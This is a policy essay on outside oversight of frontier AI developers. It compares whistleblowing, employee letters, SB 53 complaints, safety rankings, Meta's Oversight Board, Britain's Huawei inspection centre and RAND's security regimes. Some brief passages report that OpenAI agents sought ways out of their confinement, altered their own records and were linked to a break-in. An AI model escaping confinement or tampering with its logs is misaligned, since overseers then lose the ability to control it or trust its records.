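In June, thirteen former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, wrote in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google, endorsed the letter. SB 53 has since given some employees legal protection.

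A complaint about OpenAI's security had much less effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had warned the board that the company's defences were too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He believed the warning contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied this. Outsiders could read an exit agreement and judge it, but they had no way to judge the defences, and publishing the details would have helped an attacker. The board's response to the warning is not publicly known.

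AI companies still differ in how they let employees raise concerns internally. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of nine leading companies, had published a whistleblowing policy. The policies offer several ways to report a problem, some of them anonymous, but score at or near zero on how the company then investigates it. The institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement two years after OpenAI gave up its own.

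### More than 1,100 employees sign a letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. The published list of signatories reached 1,171 names. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

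Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter alongside staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

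The letter also contained no demands on the companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause now but wanted one to be possible later. They reasoned that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. This describes the problem fairly, but it also let managers sign without changing any plans.

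Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter a week later and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws replied with their own letter, which called on all frontier developers to agree immediately among themselves on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

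The letter therefore helped to put a slowdown on the political agenda, but no company is publicly known to have delayed a model because of it. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it, but it attributed those steps to the incident and announced them before the letter had much time to influence anyone. Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor is closer to the letter's request, but he had called for stronger controls before he signed it.

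Employees have more influence when they object to a particular decision by their own employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, more than 200 of their employees signed a letter supporting the limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon still blacklisted Anthropic. The 2018 success did not last. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

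### The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53

The Midas Project is a small nonprofit that compares what AI companies promise with what they publish. SB 53 made this work more powerful, because a large developer that violates its own framework now breaks California law. The group has accused OpenAI of doing so twice in 2026.

The first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety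 law*, reported that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading. But a company that explains an ambiguous rule on the day it has to apply it will naturally choose the easier meaning. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on approximate tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

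The second complaint, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, the narrower policy that OpenAI (2026) had published in May to satisfy regulators. Under that policy, OpenAI would give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons (such as biological and nuclear ones), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

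OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and cited its assessments under the older Preparedness Framework. Those assessments cover hacking, for which OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating, "critical". But the older framework has no category for loss of control, which had caused the break-in two months earlier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a public summary of a new model's risk assessments. This complaint therefore looks stronger than the first, which depended on how to read one sentence.

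California has announced no penalty over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nothing public connects Rob Bonta's November lawsuit to the Midas Project. OpenAI has not said it will add the missing tiers. Even if a court accepted all three violations alleged in September, it could fine the company at most $3 million.

Watchdogs can do even less about internal models. After the break-in in July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had reached the "critical" level, at which its policy called for a pause in development until it had better controls. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they had, on a plain reading of the policy. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, and Johnston could not prove this without access to the unreleased model.

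In August, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 to raise the standard "across the industry", Fortune (2026) reported. This could be a sincere change of mind, an attempt to burden smaller competitors, or both. The request makes the missing tiers harder to excuse, because OpenAI wrote that requirement itself.

In November, Public Citizen and several other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* in the Russian trade publication Sostav. To order a halt, a judge would have to accept a much broader claim than that one company broke one of its own rules.

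### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to influence companies by ranking them. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it gathered public documents and news reports up to June 3 and sent nine companies 35 questions each, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They used fixed standards, so the companies could all have earned an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grades and three of the areas.

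| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
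| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

The index contains no grade for how well a company protects its weights. The institute says companies rarely disclose enough to judge this, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company with good documents and poor security could therefore score well. The grades are more useful for release decisions, where they show which companies have published thresholds and who inside each company can override them.

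Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it also had to prepare for new laws in the United States and Europe, and the institute does not claim credit for the change. xAI, by contrast, fell to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. The leading companies have also retreated from their pledges to pause, which suggests that they would rather accept a poor grade than keep an expensive promise.

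The institute's research found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use", and regulators and embedded evaluators now know to ask about that period. The institute also asks largely the same questions twice a year, which makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise unnoticed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the weakened pledges to a wider audience, but the companies did not restore them.

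### Insurers and investors

An insurer can set conditions without a legal mandate. Cyber insurers commonly ask customers to use multifactor authentication, and may refuse to pay a customer who lied about using it. An insurer could similarly require a frontier developer to reach security level 3, send in its own inspectors and charge more if they found problems.

So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. An exclusion may make a business more careful about which AI product it buys, since it would have to pay for any failure itself. But it doesn't give the developer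 a safety standard to meet, and the insurer doesn't have to work one out.

There is no public record of an insurer making a frontier developer improve its security or delay a model. Insurers may never put much pressure on developers to prevent the theft of model weights. If a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to trace the attack to that model and persuade a court to hold the developer liable. An insurer that expects few such claims has little reason to demand expensive defences. A law that made developers liable for harm done with their stolen models would give insurers a much stronger reason to inspect developers' security.

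Investors might learn more, because a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue over serious omissions or false statements. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. At this stage, the agency's staff can question the company about its risk disclosures, but the public cannot read the draft.

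Even a public prospectus may change little. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, because a broad warning protects them from lawsuits. A sentence admitting that spies might steal a model's weights would provide that protection without making the theft any harder.

Investors may also push against safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance profit against its mission, which could lead some investors to value its shares less, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0. It expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, kept its role. Investors who want to know who controls the company may still not want it to delay a profitable model.

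Amazon's part in the withdrawal of Fable 5 is no exception, because it depended on Amazon's researchers and the Commerce Department's order rather than on Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

### How Meta bound itself to outsiders

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises over its handling of content. It agreed to obey the board only on whether a particular post should stay up. The board's members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries.

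Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Oversight Board and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, although the board will eventually need more. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members. The board now helps select new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees cannot remove them for how they decide cases.

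Users can appeal to the board after Meta has made its final decision on a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a few cases that raise wider questions. A panel of members drafts each decision, the full board approves it, and Meta must then restore or remove the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion on a policy. Meta has to respond publicly to this advice but does not have to follow it.

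*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for advice, but the count gives small and large changes equal weight, and Meta may have rejected much of a recommendation that it adopted "in part".

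A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the limit of the board's binding power. The board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States without seeking an advisory opinion from the board. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the change hastily but could not reverse it.

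The Oversight Board has certainly changed Meta's conduct, unlike most of the pressure on AI companies. But it has done so mainly where Meta loses almost nothing by complying, as when it restores or deletes a single post.

### Could a board rule on a model release?

Yoshino and Lemos want frontier developers to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they ask that these bodies have irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and fixed terms with removal only for cause, and that the company reply publicly to both rulings and advice. They have an interest in promoting their own institution, Meta's Oversight Board, but they call it a work in progress.

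Some consider Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but too secretive. The trust has now appointed a majority of Anthropic's board, but its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it. It chooses directors and does not rule on releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but does not publish its reasons.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five choices for a company designing a board: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which a board could reduce risk. The board could review the company's risk assessment, order an outside one and, if it had the power, veto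 or delay the release.

They also describe how such boards have failed. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon put the drones on hold amid the outcry. A mass resignation can therefore work, but the members who resign give up their seats and can't use the same pressure again.

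Members of Meta's Oversight Board can look at the disputed post, and the public can read a full explanation of the ruling. But the evidence about a new AI model may include attack methods and trade secrets, and judging it takes technical staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests a partial solution: a board for AI models could see nearly everything, publish its decision and say when the company has removed something important. Getting cases to the board is a harder problem. Nobody outside the company can appeal against a model they have never heard of, so employees and embedded evaluators would need the right to refer one.

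The board would also have to work quickly. Meta's board allows up to 90 days for an ordinary case, though it can decide an urgent one within days. A frontier developer would probably accept a decision within two weeks if the board had been following the model during training. The developer would be much less willing to hold back a finished model for three months while competitors released theirs.

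Cost is the most serious obstacle. A delayed launch could cost a developer more than Meta has put into its board's trust in total. Competition led companies to weaken their own pledges to pause, and it would also tempt a company to rewrite the board's charter or describe a new release as a minor update outside the board's remit. A board shared by several developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a delay, and a contract that an outsider could enforce would make a ruling harder to ignore.

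A better first job for a board would be to decide whether a company has followed its own safety framework. That was the question in both of the Midas Project's complaints, and nobody independent has answered it. Before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, a board could have ruled on whether the "ambiguous" sentence required extra safeguards. Its published reasons would then have guided later releases, much as a court's do. Yoshino and Lemos say a board needs standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, so a developer would have to agree not to apply a new version of its framework to a case already before the board.

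Such a board would be less suited to overseeing security. Schuett and colleagues warn that a part-time board may lack the time and expertise to review a company's risk management properly, and that other teams may become less careful if they rely on the board. Members who meet a few times a month could decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule about monitoring its tests, but they would need someone else to discover that the monitors were off.

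## Inspecting a private company's security: Huawei in Britain and American regimes

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff searched its products for weaknesses. British phone and internet companies had bought a lot of Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted to know how dangerous it was to depend on the company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined a company's products more closely than most inspectors can, and a board chaired by a British official published its findings. American regulators of nuclear plants, chemical sites and other industries usually see less, but many of them can punish a company that ignores them.

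### Who ran the Huawei centre

The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which paid for it under a budget agreed each year. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the appointment of senior staff and sponsored everyone's security clearance, at the level required of intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for clearance. Three failed to get clearance in 2017 and had to leave.

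An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Other members came from government departments, Huawei and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision. The board reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser.

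According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and found no major concerns. The government paid for these audits. They did not cover the quality of the centre's technical work, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed separately.

An inspection can be reliable even when the inspected company pays for it. Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain reported hundreds of flaws in the company's products, probably because Huawei could not choose more lenient inspectors. That safeguard is missing when AI companies hire their own auditors.

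The board also published a lot. It agreed that its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports needed no confidential annex. The reports described classes of flaw and poor engineering habits in detail, while the exact vulnerabilities were disclosed privately to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei. When Huawei objected that something was commercially sensitive, the board took this into account only as far as its duty to report risks allowed. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, usually decide for themselves what to redact.

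### Was it the same code?

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, test its hardware and build copies of operators' networks to attack. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

Reading source code is useful only if the product was built from that code. Programmers write source code, and other software converts it into a binary, the form that a machine runs. A company could show inspectors clean source code but ship a binary built from different code, either deliberately or because it had lost track of its versions.

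The centre therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence". Its staff would build a product from the source code they had inspected and compare the result with the binary that Huawei distributed. If the two were equivalent, the inspectors had read the source code for the distributed product.

This proved very difficult. The centre had earlier learned that Huawei's headquarters was sending it only part of its products' source code. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one. The NCSC and the centre then asked Huawei to analyse four products, and by mid-2018 the centre and Huawei had produced a repeatable build of one. No operator could install that version because it depended on other software that the British networks could not provide.

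The inspectors traced the problem to how Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different results from the same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains that even a match would have shown only that inspectors had the right code, not whether the code was good.

### Limited assurance

In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. It could not trace the inspected code to the code in the networks. The NCSC had also found that existing support for important software from another supplier would end in 2020, years before Huawei planned to retire some products containing it.

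The 2019 report was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six, which was an improvement, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

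Huawei's rules required programmers to use safer versions of certain memory-handling functions. In some places the inspectors found an unsafe function renamed to sound safe. Someone checking only the names would have concluded that the programmers were following the rule. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

When the board gave only "limited assurance", it was worried about whether anyone could manage the risks in the long term, especially in new products that the centre had not examined. It did not mean that British networks had become more vulnerable. It thought operators could plan better defences because the centre had told them so much about the faults.

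Huawei (2019) overstated the report's findings when it responded that they confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", meaning deliberate hidden ways in. The NCSC had said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found. The inspectors could not match the source code to the binaries, so they could not rule out every backdoor. An attacker can also use an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one.

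### Did Huawei's engineering change?

Huawei changed somewhat, mostly where the inspectors pointed to a specific fault. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), and Huawei had promised to make such verification possible for all carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Huawei had also simplified some of its build processes and removed duplicate components. But the matching was still a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep it up.

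The deeper problems remained. The NCSC had first demanded proper tracking of software versions in 2010. When the centre described many of the same failures in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings. In 2018 it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. It had made similar promises in 2012, and the board could not get a detailed plan for this one.

Later in 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment used for fixed-line connections. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem. The NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security. The NCSC directed no other repairs that year. It regarded directing repairs as an emergency measure that could not replace competent engineering.

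Replacing the outdated supplier software was also slow. Work on the networks took 18 months to begin, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after two years of reports criticising Huawei's code, the government still allowed the company a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove the equipment they already had by the end of 2027.

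In the meantime, the United States had imposed sanctions in May to stop chipmakers from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around substitutes, and that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Washington had also long pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, so it is hard to know how much the technical argument mattered. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

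The centre's work does help explain why the sanctions mattered. Huawei had begun replacing American parts in 2019, after earlier sanctions, and the centre expected to need more effort and hardware expertise to examine the new products. The board warned that this might limit how many products Britain could use. Britain had been willing to use badly made equipment whose faults it understood, but it was less willing to use equipment that its inspectors might not be able to understand.

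The centre did its job of finding faults, but neither it nor its board could order Huawei to fix them, and the board had no say over what operators bought. The NCSC had influence because Huawei wanted to keep its British customers, but the same defects still came back year after year. An inspectorate at a frontier developer would need to be able to refer findings the company has ignored to a body with the power to set a deadline for fixing them.

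### Seven American regimes

American law sometimes provides that power. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for RAND, compared regimes that make private organisations adopt security standards. Their main comparison covers seven:

| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and nuclear regulations | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
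| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | Sites with dangerous chemicals | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electricity grid | An industry body and a federal energy regulator |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | A Defense Department agency |
| Defence contract clause 252.204-7012 | Other sensitive defence information | Defense Department |
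| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Patients' health information | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard | Payment card data | A council formed by the industry |

They also draw on FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies. From these cases they identify four elements that a regime needs, and they find more security gaps where one of these elements is weak.

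An overseer first needs institutional capacity, which includes legal authority, expertise and enough staff. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the staff investigating violations fell by 30%, to as few as 60 people at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. The electricity industry's standards body had expertise but no power to enforce its standards, and some companies did not fully comply. Congress made enforceable standards possible in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

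A security requirement can specify a measure or just the result it should achieve. A rule that every site must have a fence is easy to check, but it makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus. A rule that the site must keep intruders away from the chemicals suits more places, but the inspector has to judge whether locks and guards are enough.

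A company's assurances about its own security can be wrong. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but when auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, one of the most basic protections. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanning tools used for the payment card standard missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received certificates.

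Enforcement can mean fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. The health department keeps a public list of large data breaches, which people in the industry call the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues find that regulators rarely use their harshest penalties and usually give a company a plan and a deadline for repairs instead. Huawei received many requests for plans, but its inspectors could not penalise it when a plan was inadequate.

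### Nuclear plants

Nobody may operate an American nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission can change, suspend or revoke that licence if the operator breaks the rules, so an operator that ignores a serious finding risks losing the right to run its plant.

Operators have to report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and the commission concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It has also long stationed resident inspectors at the plants, where they can walk through the site, read records and watch staff at work without an invitation. In force-on-force exercises, a trained team poses as attackers and tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. An exercise can reveal that guards are too slow or badly placed even if every document is in order.

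The closest equivalent at a frontier developer is a test in which outside specialists try to steal model weights. A company could pass a review of its written access rules and still fail such a test. The commission also publishes its enforcement actions, so other operators and the public can see what it punished.

### Chemical plants, and a law that expired

The chemical programme covered a wider range of sites, since it applied to any facility with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. About 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites.

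A high-risk facility first assessed its own vulnerabilities, then wrote a security plan explaining how it would meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and protecting computer systems. Inspectors reviewed the plan and worked with the facility on measures that suited the site. If they found a gap, the facility normally had to correct it by an agreed date. This seems a good model for AI companies, whose systems also differ, because each company could choose its own methods and the inspector would decide whether they were good enough. The regime's weakness was that the government could let the standards become outdated. Reviewers found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years.

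Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. CISA could still offer advice, but it could no longer enforce the standards. Existing fences and cameras stayed in place, but CISA could not require sites to maintain them or new sites to install them. Two years later, Mitch and colleagues still described the authority as expired.

The chemical inspection programme stopped because its authority expired, though its inspectors were as skilled and the chemicals as dangerous as before. The nuclear commission's basic authority has no end date. An expiry date can be useful in an AI law because it makes Congress reconsider rules that may be outdated. But it would be safer for the old rules to continue until Congress replaces or repeals them, because otherwise a company that dislikes inspection could escape it just by waiting for Congress to deadlock.

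### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes for AI developers and a fourth option based on cooperation.

The strictest proposed regime, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would become a regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face the toughest rules, including inspections, quarterly reports and attempted break-ins by government hackers. They would have to report any significant security incident within 72 hours, whether or not it injured anyone, so the rule would cover some thefts of model weights that California's and New York's rules leave out.

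A regulator could have enforcement powers that the Huawei arrangement lacked. A company that failed an inspection might get 30 days to repair a critical fault. If it did not, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine would reach that limit, $1 billion, in about 200 days. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until the company fixed the problem.

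SecureAI would use the government's buying power. Only developers whose models federal agencies use would have to comply, and the rules would depend on how sensitive the work was. Models that handle secret material would have to meet RAND's security level 5. No developer is close to that level, so the government would have to relax the rule, wait for developers to meet it, or stop using leading models for its most sensitive work. The plan would still address a real gap, because agencies already use some models through approved cloud services, but the developers' internal systems do not have to meet the same standards.

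In the third regime, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO), companies would form a consortium, agree on standards and submit to accredited auditors. The consortium would publish a register of certified models and could withdraw a certificate. Joining would be voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could stay out. Its competitors might also prefer weak standards to a public quarrel.

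The fourth option has no compulsory standards. The government would help write technical standards, share intelligence about attackers, help vet employees and lend companies its hackers to test their defences. That help could be valuable. CISA's team once spent about eight months testing a federal agency's defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But CISA lost some of the team's specialists in early 2025, and a company could decline the help or ignore the results.

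Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Nobody has tried any of the three regimes on AI companies, and the researchers say there is too little public data to tell which existing approach produces the best security. They interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their ratings also vary a little, since in the summary they rate FASSO "high" for limiting the burden, but in a later comparison they call its burden moderate.

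The ranking still seems plausible, because a compulsory regime reaches companies that would avoid a voluntary one. The "high" ratings for SAFE-AI are less certain. They assume a regulator with enough money and skilled people, and a compulsory regime can lack both, as HIPAA's enforcers have. If Congress passed SAFE-AI but failed to fund it, a well-run consortium might do more.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

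An inspection every two years would be nearly useless at an AI company, because a frontier developer may change its models, safeguards and internal tools every week, while a chemical tank will probably be much the same months after an inspection. Huawei's software already strained the British system. In 2019 four operators were using five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. Inspectors at an AI company would need continuing access, like METR's at Anthropic, and a rule that certain changes trigger a new check.

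Confirming that the product in use is the one that was inspected may be easier for AI models than for Huawei's equipment. A set of model weights is a fixed file, so an inspector can compute its digital fingerprint and check that it matches the model that evaluators tested. The fingerprint would not cover the filters and other software around the model, which also affect what it does. A match also would not show that the model was safe, and nobody can yet read a model's weights to find problems the way the Banbury team could read Huawei's source code.

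The danger may also come from the model itself. Most of the American regimes are designed to keep people from stealing, misusing or damaging something valuable, and RAND's proposals for AI start from the same concern. Nuclear regulation is broader because it covers reactor malfunctions as well as sabotage. But OpenAI's agents in 2026 looked for ways out of their confinement and altered their own records, which reactors don't do. An AI inspector would therefore have to test barriers from the inside and keep some logs where the model could not reach them.

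Finally, few people can do this work. The Huawei centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and rejected many applicants who could not get clearance. Six people resigned in 2019. Mitch and colleagues warn that government may lack the expertise to write and update rules for AI systems, and inspectors would need much of the same knowledge.

The shortage is easier to fix than it sounds because there are few companies to inspect. Giving each of five American developers an inspection team the size of Huawei's would take about 190 people, far fewer than a regulator would need for a million health organisations.

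## Reviewing intelligence agencies after the fact: legislators, inspectors general and civilian boards

Intelligence agencies have to hide most of what they do, so democracies appoint a few people to examine it. *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?* (Lester, 2012) calls these overseers proxies for the public. In the United States they include congressional committees, inspectors general inside the agencies and a small civil liberties board. They mostly review decisions after the fact, and most can recommend changes but not order them.

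### What the Church Committee found

Until the 1970s, Congress largely trusted intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Armed forces subcommittees were supposed to watch the CIA, but many people thought they were too close to it to be objective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. In 1974 journalists reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The House and Senate each set up an inquiry the following year. Senator Frank Church of Idaho chaired the Senate inquiry, which became the better known of the two.

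His committee found that the CIA had secretly opened Americans' letters for two decades and had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself. For about 30 years, three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant. The committee concluded that intelligence work had been essentially "exempted from the normal system of checks and balances".

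The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House in 1977. Congress also created a court to authorise surveillance (1978), an independent inspector general for the CIA (1989) and an independent civil liberties board (2007). Australia, which held its own inquiries in the same period, gave much of this work to one official.

| Overseer | Who chooses its members | What it can see | What it can do | What it can publish |
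|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | What agencies must report, plus what the committee requests or subpoenas | Write laws, authorise programmes, hold hearings | Reports, usually after the agencies have removed secrets |
| CIA inspector general | The president, with Senate approval | All CIA sites, staff and documents | Investigate and recommend | Mostly classified reports to the committees |
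| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with Senate approval | Documents and staff of federal agencies, including classified material | Review counterterrorism programmes, advise and recommend | As much as secrecy law allows |
| Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | The government, after consulting the opposition leader | Agencies' documents, staff and premises | Compel evidence under oath, enter premises, recommend | Yearly reports and unclassified versions of some inquiries |

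### Congress has a right to be told

American intelligence agencies must keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". President Jimmy Carter put this duty into an executive order in 1978, and Congress soon made it law. It covers significant activities that an agency is still planning, as well as illegal acts and serious failures. California's SB 53 is much narrower. It requires an AI developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

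Covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, has a stricter procedure. The president must personally find that an operation is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy aim and important to national security. The president must generally share that finding with Congress before the operation starts, although Congress cannot veto the operation (Deeks 2023, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*). This procedure also keeps the president from later blaming a subordinate for the operation.

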